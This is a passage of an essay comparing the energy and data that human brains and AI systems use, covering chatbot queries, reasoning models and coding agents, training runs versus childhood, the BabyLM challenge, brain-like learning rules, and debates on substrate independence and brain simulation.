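The 6 joules per word include everything else the brain does while a person talks, and Zador and colleagues stress that the brain's computation is vastly more diverse than a language model's. If we counted only the watt or so that a demanding task adds, a spoken word would take 0.3 joules, the same as Qwen in its largest batch. But then we should also subtract the GPU's idle power. The brain's other abilities are worth their energy when a task needs them, but an ability such as balance doesn't help someone who only wants a page of text.

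The ML.ENERGY figures cover only the GPU. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, metered the power supplies of the machines that run Google's Gemini assistant. The AI processors used 58% of the energy, the ordinary processors and memory in the same computers about a quarter, spare machines waiting for a surge in demand 10%, and cooling and power conversion about 8%. Adding these other uses in the same proportions raises the estimate for Qwen from 0.3 to about 0.5 joules per word. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, says that less than half of an AI data centre's power reaches the chips, which would raise the estimate a little further.

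The energy used to make the chips is harder to include. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of AI's energy use, and none of those that give a figure per task includes manufacturing. If we counted it, we would also have to count the energy used to grow, transport and cook a person's food.

Comparisons that count more of the human's energy use and emissions tend to favour AI. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, from 2024, estimates that AI's emissions per page of text are 130 to 1,500 times lower than a human writer's. The gap is that large because the estimate for the writer covers much more than the energy used by the brain, and the writer would cause most of those emissions even when not writing.

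### What one query uses

The 12 models in Olin-Ammentorp's comparison were not the strongest available, and the leading companies don't publish their energy per token. Two of these companies have published figures per query. Elsworth and colleagues measured 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to Gemini in May 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours, without giving a method, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes.

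Independent estimates agree with these figures quite well. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours. They combined published speeds for three open models above 200 billion weights with the power of a full server and its cooling. They worked at Microsoft, so they are independent of Google but not of the industry. Bahi finds that five estimates for standard assistants, including the three discussed here, fall between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours.

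Much higher figures are still cited. The 33 estimates for a short answer in Bahi's database range from 0.032 watt-hours, for a small model, to 3.3 watt-hours, a 2023 estimate based on early assumptions about ChatGPT. Oviedo and colleagues attribute many of the high figures to tests without batching. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, one such test gives about 1 watt-hour per query, adjusted for number length, while a test under realistic load gives 0.05 watt-hours.

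These figures suggest a smaller energy gap between the brain and AI than Olin-Ammentorp found. Google's 0.24 watt-hours is 864 joules, enough for a brain to speak 144 words at 6 joules each, but Google doesn't say how long the median answer is. Oviedo and colleagues give a median length of 300 tokens. Their 0.31 watt-hours is therefore about 7.4 joules a word at two tokens per word, or 5 at four tokens for three words. So a large model on 2022-era H100s, including its server and cooling, used roughly as much energy per word as the brain of a person talking.

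Later machines should use less energy for the same work. The B200 used less than the H100 in most of Chung and colleagues' comparisons, with a median saving of 35% on language models. Stronger models also need not use energy in proportion to their size. A mixture-of-experts version of Qwen 3 has 30 billion weights but uses only 3 billion for each token, and it needed less than a third of the energy of the ordinary 32-billion-weight version. Google reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year.

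### Reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, which changes the comparison much more than cooling does. On the B200, the models Chung and colleagues tested used an average of 184 joules for a conversational reply and 4,625 joules, 25 times as much, for a hard problem with reasoning switched on.

Qwen 3 32B can answer with or without reasoning, so comparing the two modes shows where the increase comes from. With reasoning, it produced 11 times as many tokens per response, and each token took 2.1 times as much energy because longer responses take up more memory, so the GPU could fit only 128 requests instead of 512. Together, these two factors raised the energy per response 23-fold to 2,192 joules, enough to run a brain for just under two minutes.

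The largest models use more. Oviedo and colleagues estimate a median of 3.9 watt-hours for long reasoning queries to models above 200 billion weights, and 10.6 for DeepSeek R1. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites a modelled figure of 33.8 watt-hours for a long prompt to GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, enough to run a brain for an hour and 40 minutes.

Energy use multiplies again with agents, which are language models that work through a job by running programs, reading the results and deciding what to do next. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) tested agents on fixing real software bugs, with four attempts at each. The agents used roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat, according to the summary in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), and one attempt could use up to 30 times as many as another at the same bug.

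No company has published measurements of its agents' energy use, so users estimate it from their own logs. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather counted 1,138 prompts to the coding agent Claude Code over eight weeks in 2026, which led to more than 14,000 model calls and used 3.2 billion tokens. He converted tokens to energy with several published factors and got about 150 watt-hours per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290. His median session used about 600 watt-hours. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026), the programmer Simon Couch estimated only 41 watt-hours for his median session. Much of the difference comes from the size of the jobs, since Hausfather's sessions used around ten million tokens and Couch's used 600,000.

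*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports metered energy use for 832 agent runs on a local device. The median was 17 watt-hours for the quickest kind of job and 98 for the slowest. Failed runs used between 0.94 and 2.9 times as much energy as successful ones. If half of an agent's attempts fail and each failure uses twice the energy of a success, a finished job takes, on average, three times the energy of a successful run.

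### An hour of writing

If a person needs an hour to write a 250-word text, their brain uses 20 watt-hours in that time and their whole body uses about 100. The table converts the machine figures into the time a 20-watt brain could run on the same energy.

| Machine's work | Energy (Wh) | Equivalent brain time |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini prompt (Elsworth and colleagues) | 0.24 | 43 seconds |
| Average ChatGPT query (Altman) | 0.34 | 1 minute |
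| Reasoning answer (Bahi) | 4.7 (range 1.1–34) | 14 minutes |
| Metered agent run on a local device | 17–98 | 52 minutes to 5 hours |
| Claude Code session (Couch) | 41 | 2 hours |
| Claude Code prompt (The Climate Brink) | 150 (range 60–290) | 7.5 hours |
| Claude Code session (The Climate Brink) | 600 (range 250–1,200) | 30 hours |

If one prompt produces an acceptable text, the AI uses 60 to 80 times less energy than the writer's brain. But somebody still has to write the prompt and check the result. If that takes ten minutes, their brain uses 3.3 watt-hours, about ten times as much as the AI. Their laptop, at the 50 watts Hausfather assumes for his, uses another 8 watt-hours, compared with 50 if they had written for the whole hour. Using a chatbot frees the writer to do something else, but their brain still runs on 20 watts.

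A long agent run, however, can use 150 watt-hours for one prompt, which is 7.5 times as much energy as the writer's brain uses and 1.5 times as much as their whole body. By this measure, having an agent research, draft and revise 250 words would be wasteful unless the text came out much better.

Agents usually do bigger jobs than this, and the comparison is closer for those. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, estimates that current agents use from the low millions to the low tens of millions of tokens to do a day of human work. Hausfather's totals come to 53 watt-hours per million tokens. At that rate, an agent using 2 million to 20 million tokens needs about 110 to 1,060 watt-hours, while a person's brain uses 160 in an eight-hour day and the whole body uses 800. A blog post, *LLMs are as energy efficient as brains*, gives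 a similar range of 50 to 500 watt-hours for a job that takes a person 6.7 hours and 135 watt-hours of brain energy.

Both calculations are rough, and neither is based on a test in which people and agents did the same jobs to the same standard. At most, they suggest that the energy agents and brains use for office work differs by no more than about a factor of ten, and that which one uses less depends on the job.

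### Where the brain keeps its lead

The brain's clearest advantage should be in controlling a body. A robot, like the aircraft that carried IBM's processor, can't wait for other users' requests to fill a batch, so b in Olin-Ammentorp's formula is 1. If a robot needed ten tokens a second from a model like Qwen 3 32B, at about 10 joules per token, its processor would draw around 100 watts, five times the power a brain uses.

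Chung and colleagues found that video input raised the energy per token by between 1.3 and 15 times compared with text. For their smaller models, the main cause was that the GPU had to wait while an ordinary processor prepared the pictures. Bahi lists 0.043 watt-hours (155 joules) for finding the objects in one picture, based on a study in which the models ran without batching. That is enough energy to run a brain for nearly eight seconds while it watches a moving scene and does everything else it does. Chips designed for cameras need far less, so this figure reflects general-purpose hardware more than machine vision as a whole.

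All this evidence is indirect. Olin-Ammentorp argues from batching, response times and the limited power available outside a data centre, and does not measure how much energy a person and a robot use on the same physical task. For many such tasks, no robot does the work well enough for its energy use to be compared with a person's.

A brain also has an advantage in long jobs that build on earlier work. About 96% of the tokens in Hausfather's logs came from the agent rereading its own record of the job, which it does at every step. Repeated text takes less energy per token than new text, but no company has disclosed how much less. With the energy factors that Couch derived, rereading accounts for about 60% of the total energy. If a repeated token takes only 1% of the energy of a new one, that share drops to about an eighth, and at 25% it rises to four fifths. A person who works on a project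 all morning doesn't have to review everything before each new step, because their brain has changed as they worked.

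## The energy and data needed to learn

Comparisons of energy per word or per job leave out how the person or model learned to do the work. People keep learning while they work, on many time scales, from seconds to years, whereas a language model learns in a separate stage that ends before anyone uses it. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, whose report on a 2025 workshop is also called *NeuroAI and Beyond*, count only two time scales in these models: a long, expensive training stage, and then use, which leaves the weights unchanged.

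### A childhood and a training run

Olin-Ammentorp estimates the energy of human learning by multiplying the time it takes by 100 watts, the power of the whole body. By this method, a night's sleep, when the brain works new knowledge into long-term memory, uses 800 watt-hours. Twenty-five years use 22 megawatt-hours, which he equates with the energy used to train a model with 10 billion weights.

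That is about right for a short training run. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, or 60 billion per token for a model with 10 billion weights. An H100 that draws 700 watts and sustains 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, could process about 750 billion tokens on 22 megawatt-hours. Developers now often train models of this size on at least ten times as much text, which uses at least as much energy as ten such lives.

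The largest models are much further from the human figure. Training a leading one takes about 2,300 times as much energy as those 25 years, based on an estimate of 50 gigawatt-hours from Zador and colleagues. They offer the number only as an order of magnitude and don't explain how they got it. For the newest models it is more likely too low than too high, because a data centre drawing 100 megawatts uses that much energy in three weeks.

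### What belongs in the sum

Sam Altman thinks such comparisons leave out most of what it takes to produce a person. At an event in New Delhi in February 2026, he answered an interviewer's question about AI's electricity use by saying, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). He counted 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time, plus the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He concluded that the fair comparison is the energy AI and a human each use to answer a question once trained, and that AI has "probably" caught up by that measure.

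MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) quotes Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, who replied that he did not want to see technology equated with human beings. His objection is moral and does not affect the arithmetic behind the comparison.

Growing up takes far less energy than a large training run, which counts against Altman's comparison. Twenty years at 100 watts come to 17.5 megawatt-hours, and a 50-gigawatt-hour training run uses about 2,900 times as much. Including the energy used by a person's ancestors narrows the gap but doesn't close it if that energy is divided among everyone alive today. If 100 billion people lived 30 years each on average, their bodies used 2.6 million terawatt-hours, enough for some 50 million such training runs. Divided among 8 billion people, that is about 330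 megawatt-hours each, or a 150th of one run. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so if the ancestors' energy is included for a person, it should be included for a model too.

It is also doubtful that evolution counts as training. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that the genome is far too small to store the wiring of a finished brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes. Recording which of the brain's 86 billion neurons each of its 10¹⁴ synapses connects to would take about 36 bits per synapse. The full list would need about 600,000 times the genome's capacity, so parents can pass on only compact rules for growing a brain, not trained synapses.

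Those rules still put a newborn well ahead of a network whose weights start as random numbers. Zador pointed out that many animals can do complicated things so soon after birth that they cannot have learned them. Zador and colleagues add that the visual cortex already has cells that detect edges before it learns any particular task. In AI, the nearest equivalent to evolution is the research that finds a good design and training method, including all the failed experiments. An energy estimate for a single training run also leaves out the energy used by that research.

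Schooling adds less to the total than one might expect. A teacher whose body runs on 100 watts and who teaches 25 pupils for 1,000 hours a year adds about 52 kilowatt-hours per pupil over 13 years. If heating and lighting the school take a megawatt-hour per pupil each year, they add 13 megawatt-hours, which is more than half of what the body uses in 25 years. The broadest count would include a child's full share of a rich country's energy use. At 10 kilowatts per person, roughly the American level, 25 years come to 2.2 gigawatt-hours, and the training run still uses 23 times as much. But this count includes cars and holidays, so a matching count for the model would have to include making its chips and supporting its engineers.

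Copying makes a much larger difference. Anyone who has the file can copy a trained model, whereas every child has to start again. If 2,300 copies each did one person's work, each copy's share of the training energy would equal the 22 megawatt-hours a human body uses in its first 25 years. With a million copies, the share would drop to 50 kilowatt-hours, which the body uses in three weeks. Developers replace a leading model within a year or two, while a person uses an education for 40 years, but a new 50-gigawatt-hour training run every year for 40 years would still come to only 2 megawatt-hours for each of a million copies. The machine can therefore use less energy for learning per worker, provided that each copy can do a person's work.

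### A gap in data more than in energy

Training a language model uses so much energy mainly because the model is trained on so much text. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on little text, estimate that Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind, was trained on more than 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard. They give Chinchilla's training text as 1.4 trillion words, but DeepMind was counting tokens, so the real number is closer to a trillion. That is still about 10,000 times the 100 million words that BabyLM allows its contestants, and newer models are trained on several trillion words or more.

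Training a language model uses less energy per word than a child's body does. The child's body uses about 11 megawatt-hours in 13 years, or 410 joules for each of the 100 million words the child hears, though it uses that energy for much more than listening. A 50-gigawatt-hour training run uses 18 joules per word if it covers 10 trillion words, and 180 if it covers one trillion. A method that let the same network learn as much from a thousandth of the text would cut its training energy about a thousandfold, far more than any neuromorphic chip has yet saved in running a model.

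Yann LeCun has argued that children take in more data than large language models do, once vision is counted. He estimates that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, so a four-year-old who has been awake for some 16,000 hours has received about 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly 50 times as much as the text used to train such a model. Much of this visual data is repetitive, however, since a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next. Blind children also learn to speak fluently without it. Vision may help children learn what words mean, but it can't be the main reason they need so few words to learn a language.

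Zador and colleagues give a different example, of a child who learns to recognise dogs after seeing a handful, while language models need practically the whole internet. This comparison includes the model's training but leaves out the year or more the child has already spent learning to see. Once trained, a model can also pick up a new category from a few examples in its prompt. A fair comparison would measure how much experience each needs before it can learn that quickly.

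### What BabyLM has found

The BabyLM competition began in 2023 to study this. Contestants train a model from scratch on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. They may use the organisers' collection, which includes 29 million words of recorded conversations with children and 26 million words from children's books. The rest comes from film subtitles, simple encyclopaedia articles and adult conversation. Since 2025, training has been limited to ten passes through the text. The tests include choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, keeping track of objects that move between boxes, and answering questions about a passage. Other tests measure how closely the model resembles people, for example by checking whether people read a word more slowly when the model assigns it a low probability.

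*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports 2025 scores that show roughly how much a better training method helps. GPT-2, an older design that learns only to predict the next word, averaged 55.4% on the language tests after training on 100 million words. GPT-BERT, which won the challenge in 2024 and also learns to fill in words hidden from the middle of a text, scored 57.3% after training on only 10 million. The organisers did little to tune GPT-2, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gain from the better method. Even without discounting for that, a tenfold reduction in text is small compared with a gap of 10,000-fold or more.

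Progress since then has been slow. GPT-BERT scored 63.0% in the 100-million-word category, where the best new entry scored 58.4%. In the 10-million-word category, the best new entry beat GPT-BERT by only one point on language. The overall average there rose from 37.4 to 42.3, but almost all of that gain came from tests of how closely models resemble people.

Small models come closer to large ones on some skills than on others. Some models trained on 100 million words are comparable to a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama at choosing the grammatical sentence. But all the small models fall short of both Llama and people on a broader set of reading tasks. They also cannot reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the mechanism for this develops only after a model has processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, several times more than BabyLM's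 rules allow, even counting ten readings of the training text. A child who has encountered far less language than that can follow a new game after a few rounds.

BabyLM's models resemble children mostly in the amount of language they learn from. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) point out that only about 10% of the 2024 winner's training text was speech addressed to children. A third came from Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by a much larger language model. The authors also find that ordering the text from simple to complex, roughly as a child encounters it, doesn't reliably help. Ten passes over the same 100 million words give a model far more practice than a child gets, since a child hears each conversation once. The organisers of the early rounds defended repetition by arguing that people revisit their memories,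 but Bazin and colleagues reply that the organisers gave no evidence that children learn grammar this way.

The fourth round of BabyLM adds Dutch and Chinese and ends with a workshop in October 2026 (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). On 8 September, the highest public score in the 10-million-word category was 42.25, by a model from Zhejiang University. An AI system ran the research that produced this result, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The score can't be compared with the previous year's best, which was almost the same, to measure progress, because the organisers have changed both the tests and the way they average them. On questions about everyday physical actions, the ten models that Yang and colleagues list scored between 36% and 41%, while guessing would score 37.5%.

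*Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, another 2026 entry, suggests that a method's gains may not carry over to a different model design or amount of training text. In it, models learned for themselves how to split words into pieces. With 100 million words, this raised one design's average score from 49.4% to 53.7% but another's by only 0.2 points. With 10 million words, the first design gained nothing.

Investors are betting that much larger gains are possible. Flapping Airplanes, a company that started in January 2026 with $180 million, wants to train large models on far less data, but its funding does not show that it has a working method. Zador and colleagues propose replacing random starting weights with a structure grown from compact rules, in imitation of the genome. They expect this to take five to ten years, and systems that organise themselves from such rules to take longer.

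### Why training takes so much hardware

A model that needed less text would still need hardware that can learn. Developers train language models by backpropagation, which handles each batch of text as follows.

- The model predicts every next token, and each layer stores the values it computed on the way.
- The computer compares the predictions with the real text and calculates the error.
- It sends the error back from the last layer to the first, through the same weights in reverse, and uses the stored values to work out how much each weight contributed.
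- It adjusts all the weights slightly and moves on to the next batch.

The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so a token takes about three times as much in training as in use. Training increases memory needs even more. It commonly needs 16 bytes per weight, because the computer keeps the weight at high precision along with its latest adjustment and running averages of earlier ones. A model with 10 billion weights, which can run in 10 gigabytes, then needs 160 gigabytes, twice the memory of an H100, even before storing the values computed in each layer. Olin-Ammentorp calls the approach "brute force" because it applies all the data to all the weights, whereas the brain changes mainly the regions involved in an experience.

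The brain probably doesn't use backpropagation in this form. A spike travels one way along an axon, so sending errors back would require a separate set of return fibres, and each return synapse would have to match the strength of its outgoing partner. Nobody has found a mechanism that does this. Synapses seem to follow local rules, meaning that each one changes according to what is present at the synapse itself. This includes the activity of the two neurons it joins and chemicals such as dopamine that the brain releases widely when something turns out better or worse than expected. A local rule doesn't require storing past activity or moving data between memory and processor, so it suits a chip that keeps each weight in place.

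Its weakness is that a synapse deep in the network receives little information about whether changing its strength would improve the final result. A single signal broadcast to every synapse can indicate that the result was good, but not which of a hundred trillion synapses contributed to it.

### How local rules have fared

Researchers have tried several ways around this. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that errors can travel back through fixed random connections instead of exact copies of the forward weights. The forward weights gradually adapt until the random feedback becomes useful. This method, called feedback alignment, did about as well as backpropagation on handwritten digits. But when Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tried it in 2018 on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, the network identified fewer than one picture in ten, compared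 with almost three in ten when trained by backpropagation. Later work came much closer to backpropagation on ImageNet by giving each return connection the same sign, positive or negative, as the matching forward connection, though that brings back part of the need for matching fibres.

Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2017, trains a network without a separate backward calculation. The network settles into a stable state, then settles again with its output nudged towards the right answer. Each connection changes according to how the activity at its two ends differs between the two states. By 2021, networks trained this way could sort small colour photographs into ten categories almost as accurately as those trained with backpropagation. The method appeals to designers of analogue chips because a circuit could settle physically, whereas an ordinary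 processor needs many repeated steps to simulate the settling.

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularise backpropagation in the 1980s, proposed the forward-forward algorithm in 2022. It sends real data through the network once and false data once, for example a picture with the wrong label. Each layer adjusts itself to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the false, so no error has to travel back. On the same kind of small photographs, it got 41% to 46% wrong, while backpropagation in a similar network got 37% to 39% wrong. Hinton wrote that forward-forward was somewhat slower than backpropagation and did not generalise quite as well.

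These experiments show that a network can learn without exact backpropagation, but their models are thousands of times smaller than today's language models. Olin-Ammentorp finds that no selective alternative yet works for large models. Part of the reason may be that researchers have little incentive to scale up a local rule on GPUs, which run backpropagation very well and would use only slightly less energy without it. The energy saving would appear only on hardware built for local learning, and few people will build that hardware at scale before the rule is known to work.

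### Mortal computation

Making every chip behave identically, so that the same program runs on any of them, takes a lot of energy. Hinton suggested giving this up and building analogue machines that use the quirks of their own components, as a brain does. Each machine would learn weights that work only in that machine. He wanted the forward-forward algorithm for these machines because backpropagation, which requires an exact description of what every part does, would be hard to use in them. He thought such a machine might run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

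He called this "mortal computation", because the knowledge would die with the hardware. The machine's owner could read out its weights, but they would be useless in another machine with different quirks. To save the knowledge, the owner would have to train a new machine to imitate the old one's responses to many examples.

By 2023 Hinton had come to believe that the ability to copy digital models might outweigh the energy they use. Thousands of identical models can each learn from different data and then average the changes in their weights, so each benefits from all the data. People can share what they learn only by talking or writing, and he estimated that a typical sentence carries about 100 bits. A trillion weights at 16 bits each come to 16 trillion bits. One person would need about 50,000 years to pass that much to another at ordinary speech's rate of ten bits a second.

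This comparison exaggerates the advantage, because most of the bits in a set of weight changes are redundant or noise, and a sentence such as "that mushroom is poisonous" can be far more useful than 100 random bits. Even so, developers already train large models by sharing weights, with the text spread over thousands of processors that hold the same model. A mortal machine could not learn that way. It would have to learn from its own experience or from a teacher, and unless it could learn from as little data as a child does, it would need to read as much as a language model, which would take far too long. Brain-like hardware may therefore need brain-like sample efficiency before its low power makes it useful for general learning. For a machine that only has to learn one body or one place, such as an artificial limb that adjusts to its wearer, low power could matter more than the ability to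 make copies.

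## Whether the brain proves that general AI can be built

Engineers don't yet know how to build a machine that learns from as little text as a child does. Many people take the brain as proof that they could, since it already does this on 20 watts. The argument has four premises:

- The brain is generally intelligent.
- It is a physical object that runs on about 20 watts.
- Whatever makes it intelligent can work in other materials.
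- Engineers can find a design that makes it work.

Few scientists doubt that the brain is a physical object and that it does our thinking. Calling it generally intelligent needs a small qualification, because no single person can do the work of a surgeon, a tax lawyer and a translator. But most people could have learned at least one of many such jobs, so the brain shows that a very general learner can run on 20 watts.

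The argument is more likely to fail on materials or design, and stronger conclusions require it to prove more about them. The weakest conclusion is that people can build general AI, whatever resources that takes. A stronger one is that general AI could run on an affordable amount of power, and the strongest is that it could run on as little power as a brain.

General AI could be affordable to run even if engineers never learned any of the brain's ways of saving energy. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a worker's hourly wage of $50 would buy 500 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A machine that did the job at the worker's speed could therefore draw 500 kilowatts, as much as 25,000 brains at 20 watts each, before its electricity cost more than the wage. The machine itself would cost extra.

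### Whether the material matters

Substrate independence is the philosophical idea that thinking doesn't require a particular material. One argument for it comes from the mathematics of computing, which shows that any general-purpose computer can carry out any calculation that another can, given enough time and memory. If thinking is a calculation, a chip can do it too. The philosopher David Chalmers argues from a thought experiment in which surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the old neurons did. Your behaviour would stay the same even after they had replaced every neuron.

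Paul Thagard, another philosopher, objected in 2022 that both arguments ignore energy. Theoretical computers need no power, but real chips inside a skull would, and they would also have to match the timing of the remaining neurons. Thagard argues that processing information takes energy and that how a system uses energy depends on what it is made of, so information processing depends on the material too. He concludes that substrate independence is false in important real cases.

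Thagard admits that this is not a strict proof. His premises are true, but they only show that the material affects how much energy a task takes. A machine that uses a thousand times more energy can still get the right answer. Energy rules out a material only if the task needs more than anyone can supply, or if the answer comes too late to be useful. Thagard is right that lateness can be fatal, since an animal that is slow to recognise a predator gets eaten. But whether a chip would be too slow or use too much energy depends on the numbers. He cites an estimate by Chris Eliasmith and Terrence Stewart that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on ordinary computers, which a single nuclear power station could supply.

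He claims only that nobody can take for granted that human thought will transfer to a computer, not that AI is impossible. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta put the objection more precisely in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026). She thinks no formal description of the brain could be both detailed enough to account for everything the brain is known to do and simple enough for people to run on a fundamentally different material with the resources they have.

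Chirimuuta reasons that evolution had to save energy, and that signalling takes the least energy when it uses whatever the material already does, as Mead's analogue circuits do. She compares this to signalling with an arm, which conveys one bit if only "up" and "down" count, but can convey many more if every angle means something. A code based on angles is harder to transfer to another object, such as a candle. Digital computers give up this energy saving and also use energy, for example on cooling fans, to stop temperature from disturbing the result. Brains had no energy to waste in this way, so she expects their chemistry to do part of the thinking. Simulating that chemistry on a digital computer takes enormous computing power.

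This is a good reason to expect that an exact digital copy of a brain would waste energy. It doesn't establish how much, and Chirimuuta herself suggests that somebody should work it out. She also sets a higher standard than general AI requires. Her "human-like AGI" is a system that has consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating the brain's own algorithms. She accepts that artificial networks that fall short of this may have, or come to have, an "alien" kind of intelligence.

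Her point about learning is harder to dismiss. How synapses change depends on chemical processes that artificial networks leave out, and these networks learn at very different rates from animals. If children can learn from so little because of this chemistry, engineers will have to reproduce its effect.

### The estimate that exceeds America's power supply

In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan estimate how much power a machine more intelligent than people would need. Their estimate starts from a simulation by the Blue Brain Project.

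- The project's computer drew 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons. One second of brain activity took about eight hours and 7.8 billion joules.
- A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, in round numbers, so simulating it would take 2.7 gigawatts. The computer would still need eight hours for each second.
- To keep pace with a living brain, it would have to run about 30,000 times faster. They assume that this takes 30,000 times the power.
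- They multiply by three because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and they want the machine to surpass people by as much as people surpass chimpanzees.

This gives 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. For their main estimate, they also multiply by 8 billion so that the machine would outdo all of humanity combined. That gives trillions of times US capacity.

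Stiefel and Coggan divide 2.7 gigawatts by the 12 watts they assume for a brain and get 900 million, but the answer is 225 million, so their totals are four times too high. Correcting this and leaving out the factor of three gives 78 terawatts for one human brain in real time, or 65 times American capacity. The 12-watt assumption does not affect the result, because they divide by it and later multiply by it. They have calculated the power needed to run a Blue Brain simulation of a whole human brain at full speed.

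Such a simulation divides each neuron's branches into many short pieces and recalculates the voltage and ion channels in each piece thousands of times per simulated second. If the computer ran at its stated speed throughout, it did about 4 trillion operations per neuron per simulated second. A neuron with 12,000 synapses, whose inputs fire 0.7 times a second, receives about 8,400 spikes each second. The simulation therefore did about 500 million operations for each arriving spike, while an ordinary artificial network would represent the spike with one multiplication and one addition.

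The obvious reply is that a machine can do what the brain does without simulating its parts. Stiefel and Coggan agree that it need not copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must carry out the same amount of computation. They compare this to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it. But the comparison counts against them, because we measure that work at the cart, regardless of what happens inside the ox, whereas they measure computation inside the neurons. They have no measure of how much computation the task itself requires. They presume that intelligence takes as much computation as the brain performs, and rule out clever programs as "shortcuts".

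They concede that a less detailed imitation might use a thousandth of the energy, but say this would not solve the problem. They are right about a machine that has to outdo all of humanity, but the saving would reduce the corrected figure for a single brain to 78 gigawatts, about a fifteenth of American generating capacity. The country could supply that much power, though it would be absurdly expensive.

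The next table shows how strongly the answer depends on the level of detail. The costs are for electricity alone, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Brain-sized system | Power | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain simulation in real time (corrected) | 78 TW | $7.8 billion |
| The same with a thousandfold saving | 78 GW | $7.8 million |
| Eliasmith and Stewart's network on ordinary computers | 0.5 GW | $50,000 |
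| Racks of TrueNorth chips with 10¹⁴ synapses | 380 kW | $38 |
| Human brain | 20 W | 0.2 cents |

The most detailed machine needs 200 million times as much power as the simplest, and nobody has shown that either would think. Stiefel and Coggan write that highly simplified neurons "will certainly not suffice", but their evidence is the complexity of real neurons, not a test in which simple ones failed. Chirimuuta mentions a 2018 study by Anton Arkhipov and colleagues in which an extremely simplified model of visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. She treats how much detail is needed as an open question in neuroscience, which seems right.

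None of these critics claims that only a naturally born brain can be intelligent. Stiefel and Coggan think superintelligence is possible in principle and suggest building it from large organic molecules. Chirimuuta thinks the only feasible route to human-like AGI is synthetic biology. Their objections therefore leave open the weakest conclusion, that people could build general AI somehow. They are strongest against the idea of copying a human mind in full detail on digital chips.

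### What brain-mapping programmes have found

The brain is an obvious place for engineers to look for a design. In 2008 the US National Academy of Engineering named reverse-engineering the brain one of its grand challenges for the century. The next year Markram forecast that a human brain could be built in ten years.

The best-known result of Markram's Blue Brain Project, which ended in 2024, was a digital reconstruction, published in 2015, of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses from a rat's cortex. It reproduced several patterns of activity that experimenters had seen in living tissue, but it covered only a small piece of cortex, with no body to control and no task to do. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* had made a similar complaint about the early simulations by Markram and IBM. They looked more like sleep or epilepsy than a cat's behaviour,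 and they lacked whole structures such as the cerebellum, which organises movement.

Markram's larger plan was to simulate the whole human brain, and the European Union funded it as the Human Brain Project. The project ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million, roughly two thirds of it from the EU. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow approach and its management, and Markram lost control of it the following year. By its end, the project had not produced a working simulation of a human brain, but it had produced detailed brain atlases, shared computing services and models of individual patients' brains that may help surgeons find where epileptic seizures begin. It also supported the SpiNNaker machines.

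Simulating a brain requires a map of its connections, and nobody has one for a human brain. In 2016, MICrONS, a programme of the US intelligence agencies' research arm IARPA, set out to map the connections in one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. Its stated purpose was to improve machine learning by finding the algorithms the cortex uses. Researchers showed films to a mouse while recording the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons, then cut the tissue into more than 25,000 slices and photographed them with electron microscopes. The results, published in 2025, map over 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses.

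The map shows that the wiring follows rules. Neurons that respond to similar things in the films are more likely to connect, even when they are in different areas, and the cells that quieten other neurons connect to particular types of cell. The team also trained an ordinary artificial network on the recordings to predict how the neurons would respond to new films, and it learned to do so. The network simulates no ion channels, so it is a small example of reproducing what tissue does without copying how it does it. But predicting responses in the visual cortex is far from explaining how a mouse decides what to do, and AI developers have not yet widely adopted any learning method from MICrONS.

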